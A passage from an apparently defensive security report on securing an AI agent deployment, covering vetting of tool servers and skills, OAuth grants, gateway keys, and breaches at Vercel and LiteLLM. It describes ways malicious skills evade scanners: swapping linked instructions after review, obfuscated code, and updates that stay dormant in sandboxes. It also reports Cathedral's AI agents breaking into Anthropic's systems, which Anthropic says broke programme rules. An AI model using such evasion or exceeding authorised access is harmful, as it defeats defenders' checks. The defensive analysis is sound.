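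The largest study of tool servers measured security flaws rather than malice. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, collected 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools between April and July 2025. Their software traced how data could move within and between tools, and reported 27,123 possible flaws. To see how many were real, the researchers sampled 100 servers and tried to reproduce all 150 flaws reported for them on an isolated machine, succeeding with 124 (83%).

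About 31% of the full set of reports involved several tools on the same server. In one example, a tool that runs commands refuses dangerous ones, but another tool can write a file that the first will run. Zha and colleagues confirmed 19 such combinations on nine of the 100 servers. When they used only the last tool in each sequence, none of the 19 attacks worked, so an assessor who reviewed the tools one at a time would have passed them. These servers are unsafe but not malicious, because they cause harm only when someone sends them hostile input. The lender's payments server could have such a flaw even though its supplier is honest.

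### The checks, in order

The cheapest checks come first, because they can rule out a component before anyone spends time running it.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Publisher | Impostors using a known name | Real publishers who turn malicious or lose control of an account | Minutes |
| 2. Source | A package that differs from its public code | Malicious code in the public source | Minutes to hours |
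| 3. Contents | Hidden instructions, fake prerequisites, recognisable malicious code | Scrambled code; material behind a link | Reading time and false alarms |
| 4. Requested permissions | Access that the task does not need | Misuse of access that it does need | Minutes |
| 5. Sandbox trial | Theft or unexpected connections during the trial | Behaviour that waits for a certain input or a real system | Setup, then minutes per run |
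| 6. Pinning | Any later change to the installed files | Harm in the approved version; changes on a supplier's own servers | Delayed security fixes |
| 7. Re-approval after each change | New harm in an update | Whatever checks 1 to 5 miss | Repeating those checks |

**Publisher and source.** The publisher check would have caught postmark-mcp, because its publisher, phanpak, was not Postmark. It is safest to follow the link from the supplier's website, since a registry search may lead to an impostor. Impersonation is common. Liu and colleagues traced 54.1% of the malicious skills they identified to one actor who used a template to imitate known brands. The check is weaker for the lender's e-mail server, because its publisher is a volunteer with no company website to compare with. The assessor can only see how long the volunteer has published software and whether anyone else reviews it.

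To check the source, the assessor compares the package with the code in its public repository. Koi Security reports that phanpak copied Postmark's official code and added the malicious line, so a comparison with the official repository would have shown that line as the only difference. Provenance records can automate part of the check by showing which source and build process produced a package. They can't show that the source is harmless, and a valid signature on a malicious release proves only who signed it.

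Unit 42 recommends using a server hosted by a trusted organisation, where one exists, rather than downloading open-source code and running it locally. This lowers the risk from an unknown maintainer, but the lender can't inspect the code or pin a version. The recommendation suits the credit bureau's server because the lender already relies on the bureau for data. For e-mail, the lender could ask its mailbox host for an official server to replace the volunteer's.

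Someone should read the skill's instructions in full as raw text, including the comments, and look for additional downloads, links to further instructions and requests to hide something from the user. A skill's name and length don't show whether it is safe. Liu and colleagues found no correlation between the size of the instruction file and the number of weaknesses, and the skill they called `math-calculator` gave an attacker remote access to the machine.

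A review of a skill's files can miss harmful instructions if the skill links to a page that changes later. In June 2026 the security company AIR tested this with a harmless fake skill that directed agents to instructions on a web page. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's own count, reached 26,000 agents. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) explains that AIR replaced the material behind the link after the review. AIR sells protection against such attacks, but the method works against any scanner that reads only the submitted files. The lender can reject skills that fetch instructions from elsewhere, or copy the linked text into the skill and approve it as part of the package.

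A registry's approval badge doesn't replace the lender's own reading of a skill. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that in late November skills.sh still listed a malicious copy of a popular skill and showed it as passing three independent audits.

Scanners also fail on deliberately scrambled code. Kan and colleagues had a language model review their malicious updates. It rejected 98.3% of the readable ones, but only 6.7% after they had run the code through a commercial protection program. NVIDIA's SkillSpector scanner rejected every protected package, including all 20 legitimate updates. Blocking legitimate updates would be a serious problem for a company that publishes a registry, but the lender has only 26 components and can simply ban code that its staff can't read.

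The assessor needs a scanner that understands model formats to check a model file. Vuksan describes malicious models on Hugging Face with the harmful part packed in an archive format that the site's scanner could not open. Using a format that stores only numbers, such as safetensors, is more reliable than scanning because loading it runs no code from the file.

A permission request that exceeds a component's purpose is a good reason to reject it, but the lack of such a request is weak evidence that the component is safe. Only four of the 632 weaknesses in the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues studied were excessive permission requests. Skills usually run with all of the user's permissions already, so they don't need to request more. Postmark-mcp needed permission to send email for its legitimate work, so that permission wasn't excessive. Restricting permissions still limits the damage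 after installation, even when the permissions requested don't reveal an attacker.

In a sandbox trial, the assessor runs the component on an isolated machine with fake credentials and watches what it opens, changes and contacts. Kan and colleagues ran 30 trials of their malicious updates and 30 of the harmless originals, covering three kinds of attack with both readable and scrambled code. The monitor flagged all 30 malicious trials and none of the harmless ones. But a version the researchers wrote to stay inactive inside the sandbox passed, then attacked in normal use. In a separate test with long documents, a trial took about 113 seconds and cost 0.7 cents in model fees, which Kan and colleagues consider expensive for repeated checks. For a lender with a few updates a week, staff time to prepare realistic fake accounts and read the alerts would cost far more than the model fees.

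A trial of the e-mail server should include sending a test message to an account the lender controls and checking the full recipient list on the mail system. Postmark-mcp would have passed a test that only confirmed delivery.

**Pinning and re-approval.** After the first five checks, the lender pins the component to the exact version it examined and records its checksum. The agents keep using that version until someone approves another. The lender should also record a checksum of each server's tool descriptions and disconnect the server if the descriptions change. These descriptions are the only part of a hosted server that the lender can pin.

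Pinning also blocks repairs. A lender that had pinned an old version of LiteLLM and never reviewed it would have missed the fix in version 1.83.7. Kan and colleagues tested a compromise that accepts an update automatically if the new file closely resembles the old one. The setting that blocked all three malicious updates also blocked 22 of 40 legitimate ones (55%). Similarity seems to be a poor guide because a very small edit, such as the one-line change in postmark-mcp, can do a great deal of harm.

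Kan and colleagues conclude that an approval should apply to the exact code someone examined, not to the tool's name. When a new version comes out, a reviewer compares it with the approved one, repeats the sandbox trial and then changes the pin. Urgent security fixes need a faster route, perhaps a same-day review, because waiting also carries risk.

A repair can create new problems, so it needs the same review. Hao and Tan fixed the mistakes in their three deliberately weak servers, which took 27 lines of code on average. Their code scanner then found no faults. They repeated the attacks in a smaller test, with 36 runs for each kind of work. The success rate fell from 33.3% to zero for email and from 75% to 50% for cryptocurrency, but rose from 8.3% to 25% for documents. With so few runs the rise may be chance, but the clean scan didn't guarantee a safer system.

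Agents that install packages need a fixed list of approved ones. With such a list, the agent in the PromptMink case could have proposed the malicious package but not installed it. Companies often enforce the list with a package proxy, a server that fetches packages for the agents. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, a package proxy trusted inside a test boundary failed, so the lender should list and vet the proxy like any other component.

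### Three proposed defences

Researchers have built systems that automate parts of this work. MalSkills scans a skill before installation, MCPShield watches a tool server before, during and after use, and SIGIL makes sure that the skill an agent loads is the one that reviewers approved.

| Defence | Test | Harmful items stopped | Harmless items wrongly flagged | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
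| MalSkills | 100 malicious and 100 benign skills | 92% | 5% | Weaker on harm that appears only as indirect guidance |
| MCPShield | 76 malicious servers, six models | 95.3% on average | 2% to 29%, depending on the model | Needs to observe the server as it runs |
| SIGIL, review stage | 779 malicious and 300 benign skills | 98.5% | 4.5% | Scanners helped to label the test skills |
| SIGIL, loading stage | 250 altered copies of approved skills | 100% | Not reported | Only detects changes since approval |

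The percentages come from different tests, so they don't show which system is best.

MalSkills checks skills for harmful behavior spread across several files. For example, a skill's instructions might ask for a diagnostic report, its settings might add a password file to that report, and its script might send the report to an outside server. Each file can look reasonable on its own. MalSkills lists sensitive operations in all the files, traces how data moves between them, and uses fixed rules and a language model to judge the result.

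On the same 200 skills, Cisco's Skill Scanner caught slightly more of the malicious ones (96%) but wrongly flagged 23% of the benign ones. Three of the other four scanners caught at most 40% of the malicious skills. With other language models, MalSkills caught 70% to 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5% to 24% of benign ones. Wang and colleagues took their malicious examples from attacks that others had already reported, which are probably easier to detect than new ones.

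The scanner's false-alarm rate was much lower in real registries than the 5% measured in the test. At 5%, a scan of 150,108 skills would have produced about 7,500 false alarms, but the team found only 220. One possible reason is that the benign skills in the test were popular ones, which may contain more installation steps and automation than the average skill. Even so, about a third of the scanner's alarms in the registries were false because malicious skills are so rare. A registry needs reviewers for hundreds of false alarms, while the lender, which might assess 20 skills a year, would expect about one at the 5% rate.

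*MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for checking tool servers. It first sends made-up requests to a server and uses a language model to check whether the replies match the tool descriptions. During real use, it runs the server with restricted access and records what the server does. Later it compares recent behaviour with earlier behaviour to catch servers that change. Agents withstood about 10% of the attacks without the system and 95.3% with it. For servers that changed after approval, the average share of attacks withstood ranged from 78.5% to 97.5%, depending on the model.

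The choice of model matters even more for false alarms. MCPShield rejected 2.35% of benign servers on average with GPT-4o mini, but 29.41% with Qwen3-235B. The initial questioning also used roughly 10 to 100 times as many tokens as an ordinary use of the server, although the lender would need to do it only once per server, not for every borrower. MCPShield could monitor the volunteer's e-mail server, which runs on the lender's machines. It could question the credit bureau's server but not monitor what happens inside it.

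SIGIL guards against changes made to a skill between approval and use. A committee reviews each skill, and members who vote against the final verdict lose a deposit. The approved skill or its checksum then goes into a registry that nobody can alter unnoticed. Each time an agent needs the skill, a loader checks the copy against the registry and refuses it if the two don't match. Shen and colleagues altered 50 clean skills in five ways each, and the loader blocked all 250 copies. When they submitted the altered skills openly as new versions, the committee rejected 95.1% of them.

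The loading result follows from how checksums work and should hold elsewhere. The review result is less certain. Shen and colleagues used automated scanners to help select and label their 1,079 skills, then tested a committee that was partly scanners, which they acknowledge may bias the result. The committee was also a fixed combination of six methods with equal votes, not a group of people with deposits at stake. SIGIL's checksum covers the skill's files, so it would not have detected the change behind the link in AIR's test.

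SIGIL works only if the AI provider makes its loader the only way to load skills. The lender could get much of the benefit without SIGIL, because its engineers wrote the orchestrator and two of the sub-agents. They could store a checksum of each approved skill where the agents can't change it, and have the orchestrator check the skill's files against it before every use. Shen and colleagues measured the local part of this comparison at less than half a millisecond.

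## Limiting what each integration and sub-agent can reach

Vetting lowers the chance that the lender installs something malicious, but some harmful components will still pass. The lender can limit the damage by giving each component only the access it needs for its work. Components get much of their access from permissions that staff grant in seconds and then forget.

### How an OAuth grant works

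When the servicing manager connected the assistant to the shared mailbox, the assistant sent the manager's browser to the mailbox host with a list of the permissions it was requesting, called scopes. The manager logged in and clicked "allow", and the host returned a one-time code, which the assistant exchanged for an access token. The token is a secret string, and the host accepts requests from any program that presents it.

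Access tokens often expire after about an hour. So that the manager doesn't have to log in again, the host may also issue a refresh token, which the assistant uses to get new access tokens, sometimes for months. A grant can therefore outlast the work it was for. According to *The Vercel Breach* (2026), an analysis by the security company Trend Micro, OAuth tokens survive password changes and companies rarely review them. Some services cancel certain grants when a user changes the password, but the lender shouldn't rely on this.

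If the lender stopped using the letters sub-agent, the mailbox grant would stay in force until somebody removed it on the administration page. It might remain even after the manager left, because staff might keep the manager's account open to avoid the risk of stopping the letters.

### How a component acts for the wrong person

A borrower who logs in to the lender's website is allowed to see only their own loan, but the accounts sub-agent that looks it up can read every customer's loan. If the borrower types another customer's loan number, the sub-agent may ask the ledger server for that loan. The server checks the sub-agent's permissions, not the borrower's, and returns the other customer's balance. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with wide permissions uses them for someone who lacks them.

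FlowHunt's *MCP Authentication and Authorization*, a guide from a software vendor, gives a similar example. Alice is allowed to read only her own files, but the tool server she uses has a service account (an account that belongs to a program) that can access every file in the organisation. With agents, even someone who isn't a user could exploit the server, by hiding a request in a document that the hardship sub-agent reads.

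A longer chain makes the problem harder to catch because each hand-off can lose the name of the person who asked. The borrower asks the orchestrator, which instructs the accounts sub-agent, and the ledger server receives only the sub-agent's request to read a certain loan. The lender can prevent this by sending the borrower's identity with the request and having the ledger server check that the loan belongs to that borrower. The identity has to come from the website's login system, because a borrower could type a false name and the model might copy it.

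The same weakness can occur without any mistake by a model. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes tool servers that pass requests to another company's service and always identify themselves there by the same ID. When a user first approves such a server, the other service stores a cookie in the user's browser to record the approval. An attacker can then register a new program with the tool server and send the user a link. If the user clicks it, the other service finds the cookie and skips its consent screen, and the tool server sends the login code to the attacker, who can exchange it for a token and act as the user. The guidance requires these tool servers to ask the user to approve each new program before contacting the other service.

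The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the July specification, also limits where a token works. An agent must name the server it wants a token for, and a server must reject tokens issued for any other server and must not pass on the tokens it receives. If the credit bureau's server followed these rules and an attacker later took it over, the tokens it had received would not work at the ledger. But the rules don't determine whose loan the accounts sub-agent may read, so the ledger server still has to check ownership.

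### The Vercel and Context.ai breach

In April 2026 the web-hosting company Vercel disclosed that an attacker had entered its systems through an AI tool that Vercel had never bought. The tool, Context.ai's AI Office Suite, launched in June 2025 for individual users. Its agents built documents and could act in the user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, and Vercel's settings appear to have permitted this.

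Vercel (2026) confirmed the main sequence of events in a security bulletin. The attacker compromised Context.ai and used that access to take over the employee's account in Google Workspace, Google's email and document service for companies. From there the attacker got into the employee's Vercel account and then into one of Vercel's internal environments. The attacker then listed and decrypted customers' environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it starts and often include passwords and keys for other services.

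Customers could mark a variable as "sensitive", which stopped anyone from reading it back. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Vercel had no evidence that the attacker read any variables marked this way. Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers and later found a few more accounts. It also found some compromised accounts that seemed unrelated to the incident. Together with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket, it confirmed that nobody had altered its published software packages. It closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

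How the attacker got into Context.ai is less certain. Context.ai confirms that an intruder entered its Amazon cloud environment in March. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer and shut the product down. It concluded only in April, after hearing from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens.

Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* proposes that the breach began earlier. Hudson Rock, which sells data on stolen passwords, says malware infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February and collected company passwords. The employee had been downloading cheats for the game Roblox. Hudson Rock calls it "highly probable" that this infection led to the breach, because its database shows no other infection at Context.ai. The timing fits, but the evidence is circumstantial. Trend Micro lists the infection as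 confirmed and cites Context.ai among its sources, although Context.ai's statement doesn't mention malware. Trend Micro also corrected its article, which had first dated the compromise to June 2024.

TechRadar's *Vercel identifies more accounts 'with evidence of prior compromise'* quotes Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, as saying the attacker was active beyond Context.ai. Rauch said threat intelligence pointed to malware spread to other computers to find keys.

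| Step | Evidence | Control that could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| A Vercel employee grants "Allow All" | Context.ai | Vercel: administrator approval of outside applications |
| Malware collects a Context.ai employee's passwords | Hudson Rock's inference | Context.ai: work computers that block unapproved downloads |
| The attacker enters Context.ai's cloud and takes tokens | Context.ai, which calls the token theft likely | Context.ai: tokens encrypted with a key kept elsewhere |
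| A stolen token opens the employee's Workspace account | Vercel and Context.ai | Vercel: narrow scopes; removal of unused grants |
| The attacker enters the employee's Vercel account | Vercel, which has not disclosed the method | Vercel: perhaps a fresh login with a physical security key |
| The attacker decrypts customers' variables | Vercel | Vercel: every new variable "sensitive" by default |

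Vercel could have acted at four of these six steps. Requiring administrator approval was the earliest opportunity and probably the easiest, since it needs only a setting and someone to review requests. The last step depended on a default setting. Trend Micro says variables were not treated as sensitive unless developers marked each one themselves, and The Hacker News reports that Vercel reversed that default after the breach.

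The attacker could also use the stolen keys to reach systems outside Vercel. Trend Micro estimates that a Vercel project commonly has 10 to 30 environment variables, so a company with 50 projects might store 500 to 1,500 of them there. Not all are secrets, but those that are could give access to a database, a payment service or an AI provider's account.

In a similar theft in August 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens held by Drift, a chat product from the sales-software company Salesloft, and used them to copy data from customers' Salesforce systems. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security, quoted by The Hacker News, groups Drift with Context.ai because in both cases attackers broke into a small supplier and took the tokens it held for its customers. But companies had connected Drift to Salesforce on purpose, and an administrator would probably have approved the connection, so requiring approval alone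 would have prevented little. Narrower scopes would have reduced what each stolen token exposed.

### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 another intrusion came through software that the company had chosen itself. Cathedral, a security startup, tested Anthropic's defences under a programme that invites outside researchers to look for flaws. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that Cathedral's AI agents exploited ordinary third-party software for administration, sales, personnel and IT. By Cathedral's account, the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

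Anthropic confirms the intrusion but describes it as limited. It says Cathedral's researchers reached some sales, personnel and IT systems, but no customer conversations, model replies, source code or model weights. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) also reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to a supplier's. That is consistent with the 12 hours if they cover only the successful route. Anthropic also says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

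The fullest account of the dispute is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting. Anthropic acknowledged that the systems contained business contacts and basic account records for some customers and partners. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and not reporting everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes systems that outside companies own or run, but it's unclear from news reports which rules Anthropic says Cathedral broke.

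Each side has an interest in its version, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic has a reputation to protect. The Post asked Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, to review Cathedral's draft report. He judged the problem significant and said Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better. Neither company has named the suppliers or the flaws, so outsiders can't tell which control would have stopped the agents. Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed their fixes. The lender could do the same only if it knew which of its services would stop.

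### Approving, narrowing and expiring grants

Many business mail systems let an administrator block outside applications until someone approves them. In Google Workspace, the setting is on the page that lists existing grants. If the lender's reviewer takes a week, staff may give up on the tool or connect it to a personal account, which the lender can't see. The lender could keep the delay short in most cases by giving a same-day answer for tools that request little access and saving longer reviews for those that request access to a mailbox.

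MCP has a standard way to limit which tool servers an agent can reach. Under the Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension, stable since June 2026, an administrator decides which servers each group of employees may use. The company's identity provider, the service that handles staff logins, enforces that decision. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, the employee logs in once and the identity provider issues a signed statement of who the employee is. The agent software exchanges this statement for an access token from each server. The employee sees no separate consent screens, so central approval can also save staff time.

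Support is still incomplete. At launch, the extension was supported by only one identity provider, Okta, along with Anthropic's Claude products, the Visual Studio Code editor and seven server suppliers. One of those suppliers, Atlassian, describes its version as a private beta. The extension would not have blocked the Context.ai grant either, which was an ordinary Google permission. Obot's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization Shows MCP Is Growing Up* explains that the extension determines only whether a user may access a server. The lender would still have to decide which of the server's tools an agent may use.

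Narrow scopes restrict what an application can do after approval. For example, a send-only grant would let the letters sub-agent send mail without reading the mailbox. The drawback is that an agent that needs more access must stop and request it. The service also has to offer a narrow scope. If the mailbox host combined reading and sending in one permission, the lender would have to put its own program in front of the mailbox to block reading.

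MCP's specification tells agents to request only the scopes they need, but two of its details can lead them to request more. If a server doesn't specify which scopes a request requires, the agent asks for every scope the server lists. When an agent needs an additional scope, it should request its earlier ones again too, so that it doesn't lose them. An agent that needed to read one message may then keep that permission for the rest of its work. The lender can prevent this build-up by capping each agent's scopes and issuing a new token with fewer scopes for the next task.

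Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use them. They take little effort when a program renews them automatically, but each renewal depends on the login system, so an outage there will soon stop every agent. Long jobs also need more than one token. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that agents may work for long periods across several systems, and the July specification describes how they can request refresh tokens for this.

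Storing a refresh token with the access token weakens the protection, because a thief who takes both can keep renewing access. Neither Vercel nor Context.ai has said which kind the attacker took. The lender should therefore set an end date for the grant itself, perhaps 90 days, after which somebody must approve it again. For two grants, a 90-day limit means about eight reviews a year. Expiry doesn't help against an attacker who controls a running sub-agent, since the sub-agent will receive new tokens as usual.

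### Giving each agent its own authority

The simplest way to connect the lender's four agents to six tool servers is to have the agents share one service account. Every agent can then use every server, which makes 24 connections. The work requires only six, because each of the three sub-agents uses two servers and the orchestrator uses none.

If each agent has its own identity, the lender can allow those six connections and refuse the other 18. Staff can also switch off one agent without stopping the rest, and can see in the logs which agent acted. Separate identities take more upkeep, because somebody has to create each one, review its permissions and remove it when the agent is retired. This is a small job for four agents, but a company that starts hundreds of temporary sub-agents a day would have to automate it.

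MCP only partly supports this arrangement. Its authorisation rules are optional, and they identify the program that connects to a server without requiring a separate identity for each sub-agent inside it. The rules also don't apply to servers that exchange data directly with an agent on the same machine. Those servers should take their passwords and tokens from the machine's settings instead. If the volunteer's e-mail server runs this way, any other program that can read those settings can also use the mailbox. The lender could run the server in an isolated container, though this would take some extra setup.

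Permissions should also narrow as work passes down the chain. The orchestrator might receive ten minutes' permission to handle one borrower's request. It would give the accounts sub-agent permission to read and change that borrower's loan, and the letters sub-agent permission to write to that borrower once. Neither sub-agent could pass on more than it had received.

The internet standard OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693) provides a basis for limiting access. A program presents one token to an authorisation server, the system that issues tokens, and receives another for a specific service. The new token can carry fewer permissions and name both the user and the agent acting for that user. But the standard lets the server's operator decide how much the new token allows, so a careless operator could issue one as broad as the original.

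mcp.directory's *MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Explained (2026)* (2026) notes that MCP's new extension uses token exchange when the identity provider issues its statement about the employee. That covers the hand-off from an employee to a tool server. It doesn't cover the hand-off from the orchestrator to a sub-agent, and the lender's borrowers are not employees with accounts at its identity provider. The lender's engineers would have to build those parts themselves. Each hand-off then adds a request to the authorisation server, which should be short next to the seconds a model takes to reply. The larger cost is maintaining the rules, since every new tool needs a decision about who may use it.

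### Human approval for acts that staff can't undo

A token remains valid even if the user who approved it has left the room. *MCP* (2026), from the login-software vendor WorkOS, describes an agent that calls a tool to delete a production database. The user granted the necessary permission three hours earlier, so the server carries out the request. MCP has a standard message for asking an agent to get more permission, but none for asking a person to confirm that they still want the action.

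The lender can add this step in its own code. The payment processor supplies the payments server, where the check would naturally go, so the lender's engineers would need to put a small program in front of that server to hold each collection until an employee approves it. Instructions in the sub-agent's prompt would be a poor substitute, because an attacker who controls the sub-agent can make it ignore them. The employee should also see the amount and account number taken directly from the request, since a compromised agent could write a misleading summary.

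Human approval takes time, so the lender has to choose which actions require it. Suppose the assistant sends 300 letters a day. Checking each one for a minute would take five hours, and an employee who approves hundreds of routine letters will probably stop reading them closely. If only 15 requests a day involve collecting money, checking those takes 15 minutes. Due-date changes can go ahead without approval because staff can reverse them. Staff can't recall a letter, but a fixed template can keep most of its wording out of the sub-agent's control.

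The lender should base its approval rules on its own inventory rather than on the labels MCP servers give their tools. A server can label a tool as read-only or destructive, which could help the lender find the tools that need approval. But the Model Context Protocol blog calls these labels hints, and a malicious server could label a destructive tool as read-only.

### What one compromised sub-agent reaches

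Suppose an attacker breaks into the letters vendor and takes over its sub-agent. This is the lender's closest equivalent to Context.ai, because any tokens the sub-agent uses are on servers the vendor rents. The table compares an arrangement in which all agents share one service account with one in which the sub-agent receives its own tokens, which cover one borrower at a time.

| Tool server | Shared service account | Sub-agent's own tokens |
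|---|---|---|
| Ledger | Read any loan; move any due date | Nothing |
| Payments | Look up, cancel or collect any payment | Nothing |
| Documents | Find and read any borrower's files | Nothing |
| Credit reports | Order a report on any borrower | Nothing |
| Customer records | Read any record; add a note to any record | Add a note to the current borrower's record |
| E-mail | Search and read the whole mailbox; send to anyone | Send to the current borrower's address |
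| Number of tools | 13 | 2 |

One way to measure reach is to count the combinations of tool and borrower available to the attacker. If the lender has 40,000 borrowers, the shared account's 13 tools give 520,000 combinations. Limiting the sub-agent to its two tools, for any borrower, leaves 80,000, or about 15%. Also limiting it to the current borrower leaves two at any moment.

The last figure grows the longer the attacker goes unnoticed. At 300 letters a day, each to a different borrower, the attacker could affect 9,000 borrowers in 30 days. That makes 18,000 combinations, or 3.5% of the original number. The count understates the benefit because it treats adding a note and collecting a payment as equally serious, and a sub-agent with its own tokens can't read files or move money.

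The remaining access is still dangerous. The attacker would see each borrower's name, address and decision, and could write to 300 borrowers a day from the lender's real address, telling them to pay into a different bank account. A template that lets the sub-agent fill in only the name, dates and decision would block that message.

The one-borrower limit also takes some work to enforce, because mail permissions usually don't restrict who may receive a message. The lender needs a program that looks up the borrower's address in the ledger and refuses any other. The volunteer's e-mail server still uses the servicing manager's grant, so an attacker who took over that server could read the whole mailbox, no matter how narrow the sub-agent's token was. Replacing the manager's grant with a send-only one would prevent that.

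The sub-agent also has a key to the lender's gateway, which it uses to call Provider B's model. The gateway's settings determine how much the key adds to the sub-agent's reach. The key should allow calls only to that model, unlike the owner-level token in LiteLLM's October breach.

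## Securing the gateway that holds the model keys

Every request from the lender's agents to a model passes through the gateway, so an attacker who takes it over can steal the keys to every model provider. Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, the open-source gateway, in March and again in October 2026, using different routes. The official container image protected its users in March but delivered the malware in October.

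### What the gateway does with a request

When the letters sub-agent needs a draft, it sends the gateway a prompt and a key that works only at the gateway. The gateway checks which models the key allows and how much of its budget is left. It rewrites the request in Provider B's format, attaches the lender's real Provider B key and sends it on. It then converts the reply to a common format, records the cost and returns the text to the sub-agent. LiteLLM does this for more than 100 models. A mistake in rewriting the request can change the cost or the answer, so the lender also has to test for such mistakes.

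This design keeps the Provider B key away from the letters vendor, whose servers the lender doesn't control, but it puts all the provider keys in one place. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, explains that LiteLLM stores these keys in its database, so a break-in at one server exposes every model account the server uses.

The gateway also handles every prompt in readable form, because it can't rewrite encrypted ones. For the lender, those prompts include termination letters and bank details. Logs store another copy of these conversations and can leak both them and API keys. In March LiteLLM disclosed a fault that could copy API keys into its logs when a company used certain custom safety filters. Administrators could see the keys in the spending log, and so could anyone with access to the company's monitoring system. The lender can reduce this risk by logging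 costs and checksums by default and keeping full prompts only for a short time.

Gateways increasingly control access to tools as well as models. LiteLLM's *v1.83.3-stable* added restricted sets of MCP tools and a marketplace for skills. Keeping permissions in one place makes them easier to review. But if the lender routed its six tool servers through the model gateway, a single program would have access to its models, its loan ledger and its payments.

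New functions also bring new flaws. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, found a way past the login on LiteLLM's MCP connection and confirmed it on hundreds of public gateways. Another flaw let a logged-in attacker take full control of the machine. The lender could run its tool connections through a separate program with its own keys, so that one break-in would not expose both the tools and the models.

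### Direct connections, a self-run gateway or a hosted one

| | Direct connections | Self-run gateway | Hosted gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of provider keys | In each agent | On the lender's server | With the gateway company |
| Who can read prompts, besides the model provider | Whoever controls that agent | Whoever controls the gateway server | The gateway company |
| Who installs gateway fixes | Nobody; there is no gateway | The lender | The gateway company |
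| What one break-in exposes | Usually one provider's key | All provider keys and passing prompts | The same, perhaps for many customers |
| Switching provider in an outage | Engineers must build it into each agent | A setting | A setting |

Direct connections suit a small system. Two of the lender's agents use Provider A and two use Provider B, so an attacker who took over one agent would get only one provider's key. But the letters vendor would then hold a Provider B key on rented servers, and the lender would have to collect its cost records from several places.

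A self-run gateway solves those problems, but the lender has to secure it. Wiz scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways that anyone on the internet could reach, and 9.6% of them accepted a default master key or required no login. The scan couldn't include gateways on private networks, so the figure doesn't cover all LiteLLM gateways. The lender can avoid the problem by replacing the default key and accepting connections only from its own agents and the letters vendor's servers.

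With a hosted gateway, the lender has no updates to install but must trust the company that runs it. The lender's encrypted connection ends at that company's servers, which open a second connection to the model provider, so the company can read and change the text in both directions. The lender could not detect the reading. Changes could do more harm, because agents act on replies, and one altered account number could send money to a stranger. A signature from the model provider on each reply would reveal a change, but gateways routinely rewrite replies, which would break the signature. The lender therefore needs its own check before it sends money, such as comparing the account number with the one in its ledger.

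A reseller buys access to models and sells it on, so the customer may not know whose account is used for its requests, or even which model answers them. The lender could check the model by sending the same test questions to the reseller and directly to the provider. Much worse answers from the reseller would suggest a cheaper model, but the test can't show whether prompts stay private. Very cheap access may also depend on stolen keys, which let thieves run requests at the owner's expense. Shriki calls this LLMjacking. The lender should send borrowers' data through a hosted gateway only if the company running it names its own suppliers and accepts contractual limits on what it keeps.

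### March: a compromised scanner

The March attack began with Trivy, a free program that scans software for known flaws. According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an automated agent called hackerbot-claw took a powerful access token from the Trivy project in late February. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, replaced its credentials on 1 March, but this did not cut off all of the old access. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The group also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's GitHub add-on to malicious code. A company that had pinned the add-on by label rather than by checksum could therefore receive malware under a familiar version number.

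LiteLLM used the Trivy scanner to check its own software. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives three reasons why a malicious version of Trivy could do so much damage. LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy without pinning its version. All the build steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for other steps. Those secrets included long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages.

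The attackers used the stolen credentials to publish version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. LiteLLM believes they uploaded both directly to PyPI, and it found no malicious code in the project's main source. But CloudSEK (2026), a security company, says the infected build system published them. LiteLLM's account is probably more reliable on this point because it could examine its own records.

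LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 both collected passwords and keys from the machine and sent them to an outside address that resembled LiteLLM's own. In 1.82.7, the malicious code ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the theft occurred even on machines where nobody used LiteLLM. Some of those machines had the package only because another AI tool, such as CrewAI or MLflow, had installed it. According to SOCRadar, engineers discovered the malware because a bug made it start so many processes that machines ran out of memory, and they traced the crashes to LiteLLM.

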